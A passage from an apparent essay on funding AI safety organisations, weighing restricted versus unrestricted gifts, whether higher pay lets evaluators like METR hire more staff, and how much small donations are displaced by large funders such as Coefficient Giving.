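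Tax filings provide a check on the survey. They show that the median recipient's spending grew by nearly 50% in the two years after the gift, compared with about 25% at nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income. However, Scott had looked for organisations with stable finances and good records, which might have grown faster even without the gift. The survey answers are weaker evidence than the filings, because recipients may speak well of a donor who could give again. The Center for Effective Philanthropy itself received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

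Recipients spent their gifts slowly. Even those that received one in 2020 had spent a median of only 60% of it by the summer of 2024, and recipients held about twice as many months of reserves as the comparison group. This suggests that established organisations can handle a large unrestricted gift sensibly. But it is weak evidence about whether such a gift would help METR, which probably already has ample reserves.

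The gifts also differ in scale. For the example group, 77% of the annual budget would be about $4.6 million, so a $300,000 gift should not be expected to have similar effects. Only 8% of the surveyed recipients called themselves research organisations, while more than half provided services directly to people. A food bank can use $5 million to rent a larger warehouse and hire drivers, but an evaluator has to find rare specialists.

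#### Money for an organisation's own needs

A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause and effect, though for much smaller grants. The Compassion Capital Fund, a US government programme, gave small nonprofits training, individual advice and money to improve how they ran themselves. They could not spend the money on direct services, fundraising or construction. In *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits*, Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 454 applicants either to get this help, with grants averaging about $10,700, or to wait, and compared the two groups after 15 months.

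The organisations that got help improved more in all five areas the study covered, which included management, fundraising and leadership. They became 27 percentage points more likely to have assessed their own strengths and needs, and 11 points more likely to have a written strategic plan. They also found new sources of money more often. But the programme had no statistically significant effect on how many staff they had or whether they served more people.

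These results may understate the benefit, because hiring and expansion can take longer than 15 months. They may also overstate it, because the organisations reported their own progress and nobody had validated the questions. Minzner and colleagues could not separate the effect of the money from that of the training and advice. In the waiting group used for comparison, 52% of organisations also received some help, in some cases at workshops the programme itself had opened to them.

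The nonprofits in the trial were also very different from METR. A quarter of them had an annual income under $25,000, and 40% had an unpaid director. An evaluator with a chief operating officer gains little from its first strategic plan. The trial is more relevant to a new AI safety group of three or four people, where a few thousand dollars and some advice on accounts and fundraising might remove a real obstacle.

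Nonprofits may need such programmes because project funders pay too little towards shared costs. The Administration for Children and Families' *Building Non-Profit Capacity* (2010) gives this as the reason for the Compassion Capital Fund. It says funders often restrict their money to direct services, which leaves nonprofits little or nothing for their own organisational needs. This is an official's account and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

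Suppose each of the group's six projects costs $1 million a year, of which $700,000 pays for researchers and computing and $300,000 is its share of managers, operations staff and rent. If donors restrict their gifts to researchers and computing, the group has to find $1.8 million a year elsewhere. It may end up with money for research but nobody to manage the projects. A donor who wants to pay the full cost of a project would need to add about 43% to the cost of its researchers and computing.

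This matters more for AI safety than the evidence from food banks and youth clubs might suggest, because managers and operations staff are among the hardest people for these organisations to hire. Charity Navigator reports that some donors now restrict gifts to overheads for this reason. Such a gift has the same weakness as any other restricted gift, because if the organisation was going to pay its rent anyway, money for rent frees money for something else.

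### Pledges, milestones and named posts

A donor can keep some control without tying a gift to one project. Multi-year pledges are the simplest way to make permanent hiring easier. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, a donor could promise $900,000 over three years instead of giving $300,000 now and deciding later whether to renew. The promise lets the organisation offer a secure job, and the donor can keep most of the money invested until it falls due.

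HHMI keeps paying for two years after an appointment ends. A donor could usefully make a similar promise to pay for one more year if they decide to stop giving. The organisation would then have time to replace the money, and the donor would not be bound to support poor work for long. Scott's recipients made similar plans for themselves, with nearly 60% intending to spread the money over two to five years and another 36% over six years or more.

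*Milestone payments* release part of a gift when the organisation completes an agreed step. If a donor pays $150,000 at the start and another $150,000 on publication, the donor loses less if the project fails. But the organisation can't safely spend the second payment before it arrives. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of publishing on time, the second payment is worth $105,000 on average, but it still needs $150,000 in reserve to pay people until the payment arrives.

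Evaluators may also be delayed when a company is slow to provide access to a model or an urgent investigation takes staff away. Paying only for a particular finding would be unfair and, worse, would give readers a reason to distrust the result. The evidence from biomedicine also counts against early milestones for exploratory research, since HHMI's scientists seem to have benefited from being free to fail at first. Milestones suit work whose completion anyone can recognise, such as building software or buying equipment.

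Retrospective funding, which pays people for work they have already finished, lets a donor judge the result without giving instructions beforehand. Zvi recommends it for people with an exceptional record. An unrestricted gift to an organisation that produced a good study works in much the same way. The gift comes too late to affect that study, but if donors gave this way regularly, researchers could take on risky projects with more hope of reward.

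A *gift tied to a named post* pays for a position such as research manager. It is less restrictive than a project gift because the manager can move from one project to another as plans change. But if the post already exists or is in next year's budget, the gift mostly frees money for other uses. If the organisation can't find a suitable person, the money goes unspent.

A donor can deal with that last problem by making the pledge conditional on the hire. For example, they might promise $300,000 a year for three years, starting on the day a new research manager begins work. No money sits unused during the search, and the donor can give the first year's money elsewhere if the search fails. The pledge should not set a deadline that tempts the organisation to hire a weak candidate. A conditional pledge would add little at METR, which can already afford the salary. It could help an organisation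 with a short runway, such as Palisade, if other money keeps the rest of the organisation going.

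## Whether more money brings in more staff

A pledge to pay for a new post achieves something only if a suitable person takes the job. Those who favour paying for capacity expect better pay and recruiting to attract that person. Those who would rather fund advocacy or training expect the money to go unspent, or to raise the pay of people who would have joined anyway.

They disagree about the *responsiveness of labour supply* (economists call it elasticity), which is the percentage rise in staff for each 1% rise in pay. If METR raised its pay by 10% and could then employ 20% more researchers of the same standard, the responsiveness would be 2. If it could employ only 3% more, the responsiveness would be 0.3.

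### What one more researcher costs

Suppose an organisation employs *N* people at a salary of *w*, and the responsiveness is *e*. Adding one person means growing by a fraction 1 ÷ *N*, which takes a pay rise of 1 ÷ (*e* × *N*). If everybody gets the rise, it adds *w* ÷ *e* to the payroll, on top of the newcomer's own salary:

cost of one more person = *w* × (1 + 1 ÷ *e*)

With a salary of $300,000, the cost varies a great deal:

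| Responsiveness | Cost of one more person | Share of the extra payroll that buys more staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $1,300,000 | 23% |
| 1 | $600,000 | 50% |
| 3 | $400,000 | 75% |
| 10 | $330,000 | 91% |

In the earlier example, a group of 12 had to raise salaries from $250,000 to $350,000 to attract two more researchers. Staff rose by 17% and pay by 40%, so the responsiveness of staff numbers to pay was about 0.4. The formula overstates the cost if an organisation can easily pay a newcomer more than existing staff, but that is difficult for an organisation that advertises its salary ranges, as METR does.

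Staff numbers usually respond more to funding at one organisation than across the whole field. If METR grows from 35 people to 42 and five of the seven recruits come from other safety groups, METR has grown by 20% but the field has gained two people. Staff numbers also respond more over five years than over six months, because people have time to retrain.

### METR's record

METR received its first very large grant in October 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the amount as about $17 million, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research institute.

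In a later appeal for donations, Barnes said that growing the team was METR's central constraint and that fundraising limited recruiting to some degree. The appeal almost certainly dates from 2025, because a reader replied to congratulate METR on winning the Audacious money "last year". Barnes explained in the appeal that METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, so it has to hire staff who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies and compete with those companies on pay.

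In November 2025, METR was still asking for money and announced that Tom Cunningham, an economist most recently at OpenAI, had joined. In February it wrote that it was "currently investing heavily in hiring". In its next report, it described recruits from top PhD programmes, a nonprofit founder and the infrastructure contractors it had made permanent.

Barnes told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR was short of talent rather than money, when it was already advertising salaries of up to $503,000. She would ideally make the team several times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how AI systems reason internally.

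By September donors had committed around $71 million over six months, and METR had announced three well-known recruits: Joe Benton, Josh Engels and Ryan Greenblatt. Engels and Greenblatt were among the 25 technical staff on METR's website in late November.

Barnes's two statements are consistent if METR had by then raised more money, offered higher pay, hired some people, and reached the point where each extra dollar brought in fewer staff. But neither statement included figures on how many candidates had turned METR down over pay.

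The headcount figures are too rough to settle the question. Press reports put METR at 30 people in April and about 35 in August, and a rounded figure can easily be off by two or three. In November, METR's website listed 32 technical and operations staff, besides the leadership and policy teams. If those two teams had eight people in total, METR had about 40 staff, a third more than in April. At that rate it would take nearly two years to double from 30, and Barnes wants METR to grow by much more than that.

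Some of this growth is also smaller than it looks, because a contractor who becomes an employee adds one to the headcount but may do much the same work as before.

METR's money grew faster than its staff. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including a share of rent and computing, 35 people cost $17.5 million a year, and $71 million would support them for about four years. METR would need about 71 people to spend it in two. Donors may have spread their commitments over several years, so an unspent balance would not by itself mean that hiring had failed.

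### Recruits who came for other reasons

Benton and Engels reportedly gave the Hugging Face attack as their reason for leaving their companies. If so, their arrival at METR is weak evidence of whether higher pay would attract others. Responsiveness is how many more people would join at a higher salary if nothing else changed, but the attack made some people more willing to work for METR at its existing salary.

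The attack may also have encouraged donors. METR's commitments, the attack and the new hires all came within a few months of one another, so METR's income and staff would have risen together even if neither had caused the other.

But money may have been necessary even if it wasn't the motive. A researcher alarmed by the attack still has to pay for housing in Berkeley, and might not have joined METR if it had offered $150,000. METR could hire such people quickly because it had the funds ready. If so, donors' earlier gifts helped, but another gift now would help much less because METR can already match company salaries.

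Other people have given up a lot of money by leaving AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI two months before his shares in the company would have started to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His case shows that pay doesn't keep everyone at an AI company, but one resignation doesn't establish how common this is. He also did not leave for a better offer elsewhere.

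A larger group may be open to persuasion. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI was advancing faster than people could control, 金融界 reports. If one in 50 of them moved to METR, they would roughly double its technical staff. But signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, and many of the signatories may not have the skills METR needs.

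#### Shares, access and authority

METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was close to what the companies offer but without shares. For a researcher whose shares are worth a lot, a pay rise that METR could afford might make little difference. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year in salary and the same again in shares, and METR matches only the salary. Raising METR's salaries by 10% would close a tenth of the gap and cost $1.75 million a year for 35 people on that salary.

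Pay could matter much more to people outside AI companies. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. The evaluator METR could offer a professor a similar rise, so evaluators looking for economists or statisticians may find them quite responsive to pay.

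The companies are making the same offers, though, and Hashim suggests that access to what happens inside an AI company may tempt outside experts even more than the salary. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argued that decisions made out of public view inside the companies will matter more than most people realise.

METR can now offer some of that access through its placement at Anthropic. The access may help with recruiting more than another $50,000 in salary would, but donors can't buy it directly.

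Painter thinks regulation would help similarly. He told Business Insider that more company employees might join METR if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then expand very quickly. People may want to know that somebody will act on their findings before they give up shares to produce them. Painter wants the field to expand, but the White House agreement and the placement at Anthropic offer an early test of his forecast. If he is right, METR should have received noticeably more applications from company staff since October, even for jobs whose pay did not change.

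### Evidence from American research budgets

Governments have often spent more on research when the number of trained researchers could not rise quickly. The best-known study of what happens then is *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* by the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998). Most research spending goes on researchers' salaries, so Goolsbee used wage data from a large US household survey to test how scientists' pay changed when the federal government spent more on research.

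Pay for scientists and engineers rose significantly, and the higher wages took up a good part of the extra spending. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the study, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. A general boom should have raised pay for the second group too, so the pattern supports the explanation that the extra spending caused the rise.

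Goolsbee estimated that, because of these wage effects, the usual estimates of how much research policy achieves could be 30–50% too high. The true effect would then be about two-thirds to three-quarters of the usual estimate. So government money still produced most of the research its supporters claimed for it, even with a supply of researchers that he calls "quite inelastic".

Goolsbee's figures don't apply directly to METR. Federal research spending was large enough to move the pay of whole professions, whereas $71 million is tiny beside what AI companies spend on staff. METR can't noticeably raise pay for machine learning engineers in general, but it can for the few dozen or few hundred people who could evaluate a frontier model and would consider working at a nonprofit, so Goolsbee's result is more relevant to that group. He also measured what researchers earned, not how good their work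 was, and higher pay might attract better people as well as more of them.

Higher pay also spreads to employers who got none of the new money, because they compete for the same people. Suppose METR raises its salaries by 10%, and other safety organisations, which together employ 100 people at $250,000 each, match the raise to keep them. Those organisations would pay $2.5 million a year more for the same work. Their donors would bear that cost, which would not appear in METR's accounts.

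AI companies put the same pressure on nonprofits, on a much larger scale. When established companies in an industry spend more on research, fewer new companies tend to start there, and the effect is stronger where the supply of researchers responds less to demand. Independent evaluators need the same researchers as the AI companies, even though they don't compete with them in the usual sense.

#### The doubling of the NIH budget

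Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, and the money brought in more people. Universities expanded their laboratories and took on more doctoral students and young researchers. Many more scientists also applied for grants.

NIH then had a budget that no longer kept up with prices, while the scientists it had helped to train were competing for grants. As a result, the share of research project applications it funded fell from roughly three in ten at the height of the expansion to about two in ten by 2006, and young researchers had trouble starting careers.

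More money therefore did bring in more biomedical researchers, but slowly. This is somewhat reassuring for a donor who expects the field to need evaluators in 2031, but METR's vacancies are for 2026. NIH's experience also shows the danger of hiring people on money that later stops growing. Multi-year pledges reduce that danger but do not remove it.

The American budget doubling is weak evidence about how many researchers a given sum attracts, because it happened once, across the whole country, and nobody can compare it with an otherwise similar country that left its budget alone. American laboratories could also fill junior posts with students and with postdoctoral researchers from abroad at modest pay, whereas safety organisations already have more junior applicants than they can supervise.

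In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Paul Romer (2001) criticised the American government for subsidising companies' demand for researchers without asking whether universities would train more of them. The same argument favours funding training over salaries in AI safety, provided the training produces the senior people who are scarce.

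Any employer's claim of a shortage also warrants caution. In the 1980s, company leaders and the US National Science Foundation warned that the country would run short of scientists and engineers. Wage and employment data did not support the claims, and the foundation's head eventually apologised. An employer that reports a shortage may just want more candidates at the salary it already offers. METR's claim is more credible because it pays very well by nonprofit standards, but that alone doesn't rule out that higher salaries would attract more people.

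### Where the recruits come from

Even if higher pay does bring METR more staff, a donor to AI safety should care what those people would have done otherwise:

net gain = value of their work at METR − value of the work they would have done elsewhere

Suppose that a researcher's year at METR is worth 100 points and costs $500,000. The other values in this table are invented too.

| What the recruit would have done | Value of that work | Net gain | Cost per 100 points gained |
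|---|---|---|---|
| Research at another safety nonprofit | 80 | 20 | $2.5 million |
| Safety research at an AI company | 60 | 40 | $1.25 million |
| Software work unrelated to AI safety | 0 | 100 | $500,000 |

A hire from another nonprofit costs five times as much per point as one from outside the field. It can still be worthwhile if the person is much better suited to METR, or if the other nonprofit has run out of money and would have let them go.

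The former employer may also find a replacement. If Redwood lost a researcher to METR and had an even chance of hiring someone from outside the field whose work was worth 60, the expected gain in the first row would rise from 20 to 50. Hiring the replacement from Apollo would only move the gap to Apollo. In a field short of senior people, the post may well stay empty for a long time.

Among METR's recent recruits, Greenblatt is the clearest example of someone who left another safety organisation, since he was Redwood's chief scientist. He may do more good at METR, which has wider access to AI companies' models and data, but Redwood has lost much of what METR gained. Cunningham's move from OpenAI is closer to a pure gain, though economists inside AI companies can also do research the public needs.

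METR has relied on Redwood for hires before. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, Barnes called Redwood's community building METR's biggest single source of hires. Three employees and two people on trial had come through Redwood's courses, job applications or staff. Redwood did not necessarily lose out when METR hired people who had only taken a course or applied for a job there. Redwood had paid to find and train people METR could use, as should happen when organisations share a pool of candidates.

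#### The dispute over METR's staff

On the forum LessWrong, Barnes denied that METR had taken many people from other technical safety work. She thought only around two or three of its current staff had held full-time technical safety roles before joining, and said she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

A critic replied that 14 staff, whom they named, had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably have worked on a related project if METR had not existed. Barnes went through the list and accepted three of the names, including her own, with some reservations, and added a colleague the critic had missed. She was unsure about one person and thought it reasonable to count another, who had been a grantmaker. Most of the rest had worked in policy, held part-time or temporary research posts, or been students. METR hired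 one partway through a doctorate and another straight from an undergraduate degree.

METR had taken between four and 15 people from the field, and the range comes almost entirely from differing definitions of who counts. Barnes counted people who held a full-time technical safety job, while the critic included people who might otherwise have found useful safety work of any kind. The critic also doubted that technical researchers were vastly more important than other staff.

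The critic's definition is closer to what a donor needs, because a student whom METR hires can't join Redwood the following year. But someone's past years around the field are poor evidence of what they would have done next. Some of the 14 might otherwise have gone to an AI company or left safety work. Barnes noted that more than one of them had few good alternatives at the time for personal reasons, such as limits on where they could live. The true number therefore probably lies between the two counts, and nobody can establish it from a list of past jobs.

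Barnes thought that AI companies, above all Anthropic, had taken far more talent than METR. She named about 30 people at Anthropic with several years of experience in technical safety, most of whom had previously worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and guessed that there were about 30 more she was less sure about. Barnes was trying to correct a third participant's earlier claim about METR. That participant accepted that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the companies.

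There are reasons to welcome recruits from company safety teams, even though their earlier work had value. A company with thousands of employees and plenty of money can refill a post more easily than Redwood can, and an evaluator's findings reach governments and the public. But a good safety researcher inside a company may be able to change a model before anyone outside has seen it, so whether a move to METR is an improvement depends on how freely that researcher could act inside the company.

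### Observations that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be whether more candidates accept job offers after a pay rise. If METR raised the salary for a post without changing anything else about it, and many more suitable candidates accepted, the supply of staff would be responsive to pay. But if the extra recruits came mainly from other safety nonprofits, METR would have gained more than the field. Records of where each recruit had worked, what other offers they held, and whether their former employer replaced them would show how much the field had gained.

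METR could help separate the effect of pay from that of events by comparing applications in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, after its placement at Anthropic and after a change in salary. A jump after the first two but not the third would suggest that people respond more to the importance of the work and the chance to influence it than to money. Someone outside METR could also interview candidates who declined, since people may not tell an employer that they wanted more money.

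No evaluator makes enough job offers to learn much from its own records about how pay affects acceptance. Suppose that half of candidates accept at the current salary and 70% would accept at a higher one. An organisation would need to make about 93 offers at each salary to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. METR, with about 35 staff in August, might take a decade to make that many. A dozen safety organisations that pooled anonymous records of their offers could gather enough data in a year or two, if each made around ten offers a year and some of them varied their pay.

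Until someone collects such records, the evidence points to more money bringing in a moderate number of extra staff across the field but few at METR. Goolsbee's results suggest that money usually buys some additional research even where researchers are scarce, and METR grew as its funding did. But METR has already made the salary increases most likely to help it recruit, and candidates who join it now mostly give up company shares. A smaller group that pays $150,000 and loses candidates to employers paying $250,000 has much more to gain from a donor's money, especially if those employers are outside AI safety.

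## Whether a gift adds to what large funders would give

A donor who finds an organisation with a good use for more money still has to ask whether someone else would have supplied it. *Displacement*, which donors often call funging, is the part of a gift that another funder cancels by giving less than it otherwise would. AI safety is unusually prone to displacement because one funder supplies so much of the money.

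### How displacement works

Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million for next year and has raised $6 million. A large funder has decided to cover the shortfall, currently $4 million. Another donor then gives $50,000. The large funder sees this in the evaluator's accounts and gives $3.95 million instead. The evaluator still has $10 million, so the $50,000 gift has added nothing to its budget.

The result depends on the rule the large funder follows:

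| Large funder's rule | Its grant without the gift | Its grant with the gift | What the evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top the evaluator up to $10 million | $4 million | $3.95 million | $0 |
| Give a fixed $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $50,000 |
| Give as much as possible, up to 40% of the total | $4 million | $4.033 million | $83,000 |
| Never look at the evaluator | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

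An outside gift can increase what a large funder gives if the funder caps its share of an organisation's total funding. With a cap of *c*, each outside dollar allows the funder to add *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars, which is 67 cents at a cap of 40% and a full dollar at 50%. This applies only if the funder wants to give more than the cap currently allows.

A fixed grant keeps a gift from displacing the funder's money only until the funder decides on the next grant. If the funder finds an extra $50,000 in the evaluator's reserves a year later, it may cut the next grant by that amount.

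A small gift can displace a large funder's money even if the funder rounds its grants. If the funder rounds to the nearest million dollars, a $50,000 gift has a one in 20 chance of reducing a $4 million grant by $1 million, an average reduction of $50,000. Small gifts avoid this displacement when the funder ignores the organisation's other income.

Displaced money isn't lost, because the large funder can spend it on something else. If *d* is the displaced share of the gift,

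value of a dollar given = (1 − *d*) × value at the organisation + *d* × value of the funder's next use for it

If the gift is worth 100 points at the evaluator and the funder's next grant would be worth 80, complete displacement loses only a fifth of the gift's value. The loss is larger if the funder leaves the money unspent or has different aims. A commenter on Barnes's fundraising appeal raised this issue about METR, whose Audacious Project grant showed that it could raise money outside the effective altruism movement. The commenter thought such money would otherwise do little good, so displacing it would be a real loss, and suggested that individuals give elsewhere.

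### How much comes from one funder

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Around the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote that over half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, and that organisations able to take its money often got 80% of their funding from it. Estimates in the *ai safety funder bulletin* show how the main funders' giving has changed since then:

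| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| All funders listed, including smaller ones | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

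On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half, although its giving more than doubles. The figures are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and because Longview's 2026 figure is double its total for the first half of the year.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share also looks smaller to an organisation that evaluates OpenAI, which may not want the OpenAI Foundation's money because the foundation owns a large stake in the company. Without the foundation's money, Coefficient Giving's expected share in 2026 is about 65%.

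Coefficient Giving's growth sped up during the year. In May, lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser) expected it to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants. Lawsen, in *More on Deferral*, gave a similar figure for all its work on global catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's later update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, forecasts more than $1 billion for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, not counting biosecurity. That work received $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

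Much of this went to a few organisations. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its grantmakers also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A $50,000 gift to Redwood would be less than a thousandth of the amount recommended for it, and Redwood has presumably already planned for its most useful hires.

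A surge in funding can lower the value of other donors' gifts, even when no gift displaces another. In global health, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell in July 2026. Both organisations then lowered their funding thresholds, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, so the opportunities left for other donors are worse on average. The same has probably begun to happen in AI safety research, though Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals.

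### The shortage of grantmakers

A grantmaker finds, assesses and recommends grants for a funder. Julian Hazell, who had just left that job at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time in AI safety. He had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If 50 people have to allocate $1.8 billion a year, each is responsible for $36 million, or about $20,000 per working hour.

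Grantmakers say that a shortage of staff, rather than money, limits how much they give. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving's technical team was about to finish a year with over $140 million in grants, up from $40 million the year before. He thought the grants were on average about as good as before. The team's headcount had tripled, but it still had only three grant investigators. Mendel was the last candidate under consideration when he joined, so the post would have stayed empty if he had declined.

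The figures fit his explanation but don't prove it, because Good Ventures also had to be willing to spend three times as much. Coefficient Giving has since found ways to give more with each grantmaker's time. It reports that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. So part of the shortage came from its own procedures, though Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main limit.

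Marcus Abramovitch, whose estimate of the field's size came up earlier, objected to the appeals for more grantmakers in the discussion under lukeprog's post. With about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, there are 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to cover. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant, and many grants are renewals that should need less review.

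A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that Abramovitch should have counted everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing such people in. They may choose a gap in the field, look for a founder and help set up the organisation. Even renewing a grant can involve advising on strategy and hiring. In one example from Mendel, a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million, and they founded a company that checks software mathematically.

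Abramovitch was not persuaded, arguing that if funders have plenty of money and too few projects, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves. Aaron Scher, in the same discussion, rightly questioned whether grantmakers can reliably create good new organisations. He thought this was the main uncertainty and had seen too little evidence to be confident. The ratio alone can't show how many grantmakers the field needs, since three difficult start-ups may take more work than 20 renewals. But one successful company doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal from Coefficient Giving, attributes most of the field's gaps to a lack of promising applications. Another grantmaker would help with that only by finding people who wouldn't otherwise have applied.

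Whichever side is right, large funders have little reason to look at small projects. A grantmaker who normally places $20,000 an hour could place $200,000 in the ten hours it might take to assess a $50,000 proposal. The bulletin's figures suggest this affects what gets funded. Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund, an online platform, made 234, averaging about $26,000. Manifund relies partly on *regranting*, in which donors give money to a person or fund that then chooses the final recipients, so it can use the judgement of people who don't work for a funder.

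A small donor who knows a field well can therefore contribute time as well as money, by assessing a project that no grantmaker will read about. The gift is also unlikely to displace a large funder's money, because that funder would never have looked at the project. However, 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, where the projects still looking for money include some that other funders turned down for good reasons. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm for grantmaking somewhat, but this warning runs counter to that enthusiasm.

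### Why well-regarded organisations still had funding gaps

In May 2026, Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving didn't give more to organisations it already knew, if grantmakers were so short of time. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. He offered the list as an illustration rather than a considered recommendation. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these.

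In the discussion under lukeprog's post, Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still lack money. Each reason has different consequences for someone with $50,000 to give.

Some organisations are trying to diversify their funders, and money from other funders is scarcer for them than money from Coefficient Giving. A small donor's gift to one of these organisations shouldn't displace other funding. If the organisation limits Coefficient Giving's share of its funding, the gift may also let it accept a larger grant from Coefficient Giving. The donor can ask what the limit is and whether Coefficient Giving has offered more than the organisation can accept.

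Other organisations could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Here too, a gift doesn't replace money from Coefficient Giving, which wasn't going to pay for the work. But people with access to private information have judged that work less useful than their other options. A donor should have a reason to disagree with them, or at least no better use for the money. Someone with $50,000 may well have no better use for it, since they can't fund most of the projects that Coefficient Giving is comparing the work with.

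An organisation may also have found a new use for money since its last grant. Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues can't check for this at every grantee every few months. If the next review is nine months away and the funder then subtracts the gift from its grant, the donor has in effect lent the organisation $50,000 for nine months. That could be very useful to a group that would otherwise lose a good recruit, but almost useless to one that already has enough money for two years.

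Finally, the organisation may be waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or a larger grant. A gift again gives the group more time, but the group doesn't know what the decision will be. A donor could promise to cover salaries for some months if the decision comes late. This might let the group keep its staff, and would cost the donor nothing if the grant arrived on time.

Muehlhauser added that outsiders may have old information, because an organisation can receive a huge grant before anyone hears about it. Funding can also change quickly. METR had its $71 million in commitments by September, four months after Alexander put it on his list. Another participant in the discussion noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year.

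These reasons answer only part of Alexander's question. If five organisations could each put $10 million to good use, giving it to them would take little of a grantmaker's time. A staff shortage therefore can't be the main reason the money stays unspent. Coefficient Giving must also expect to find something better to do with it later. Muehlhauser's account supports this reading. He expected most of his team's new staff time to go to strategy and starting organisations, and contrasted this with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's practice of responding to applications.

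Even if grantmaking is as difficult as Coefficient Giving suggests, it doesn't follow that the Survival and Flourishing Fund might be doing harm, as Alexander had wondered. Muehlhauser said he was happy to fund many of the same groups generously and guessed that his four reasons explained many of their gaps. In a few cases, he knew something that made him less keen. A reader called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which reason applied to each applicant. Small donors would benefit even more from this information, because they can't spend a month or two investigating.

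### When it matters who gives

The source of a donation can matter as well as its size. METR assesses AI companies, and an employee of one of them whose wealth is in its shares could lose money if METR published a damaging report about it. If such employees had paid for a report, readers might reasonably wonder whether it was impartial.

METR has become stricter about gifts from employees of AI companies. In her earlier appeal, Barnes said METR was open to them, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." The wording seems to cover an employee who recommends a gift from a donor-advised fund, or who asks a friend to give in return for a favour.

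A teacher or a dentist can therefore give to METR when an Anthropic engineer can't. This advantage will grow if AI company employees become much larger donors, as many people expect, because their money will go to groups that accept it. An engineer and a dentist who are equally generous could do more good if the engineer supported an organisation that takes such donations and the dentist supported METR. They would have to choose separately, because if they agreed to swap, METR would in effect be taking the engineer's money.

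Being allowed to give to METR matters much less while METR has more money than it can spend on hiring. The rule matters most for a group that has the same conflict of interest but could soon run out of money. Organisations also differ in which funding they accept. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs that fund.

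Coefficient Giving is not on METR's list of supporters. If that means it does not fund METR, a gift to METR can't directly reduce a Coefficient Giving grant. The gift might still reduce what Longview's pooled funds or the Survival and Flourishing Fund give, since both are on the list.

In policy work, a donor's nationality and politics can matter as much as their employer. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from having identifiably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. This is plausible, and it is supported by the trouble Talos has had placing fellows with governments wary of American money. But one small gift doesn't change an organisation's image. If one funder provides 80% of a group's $2 million budget, a $50,000 gift from another donor lowers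 that share to 78%. Other donors would have to add $1.2 million to lower it to half.

### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times as much good

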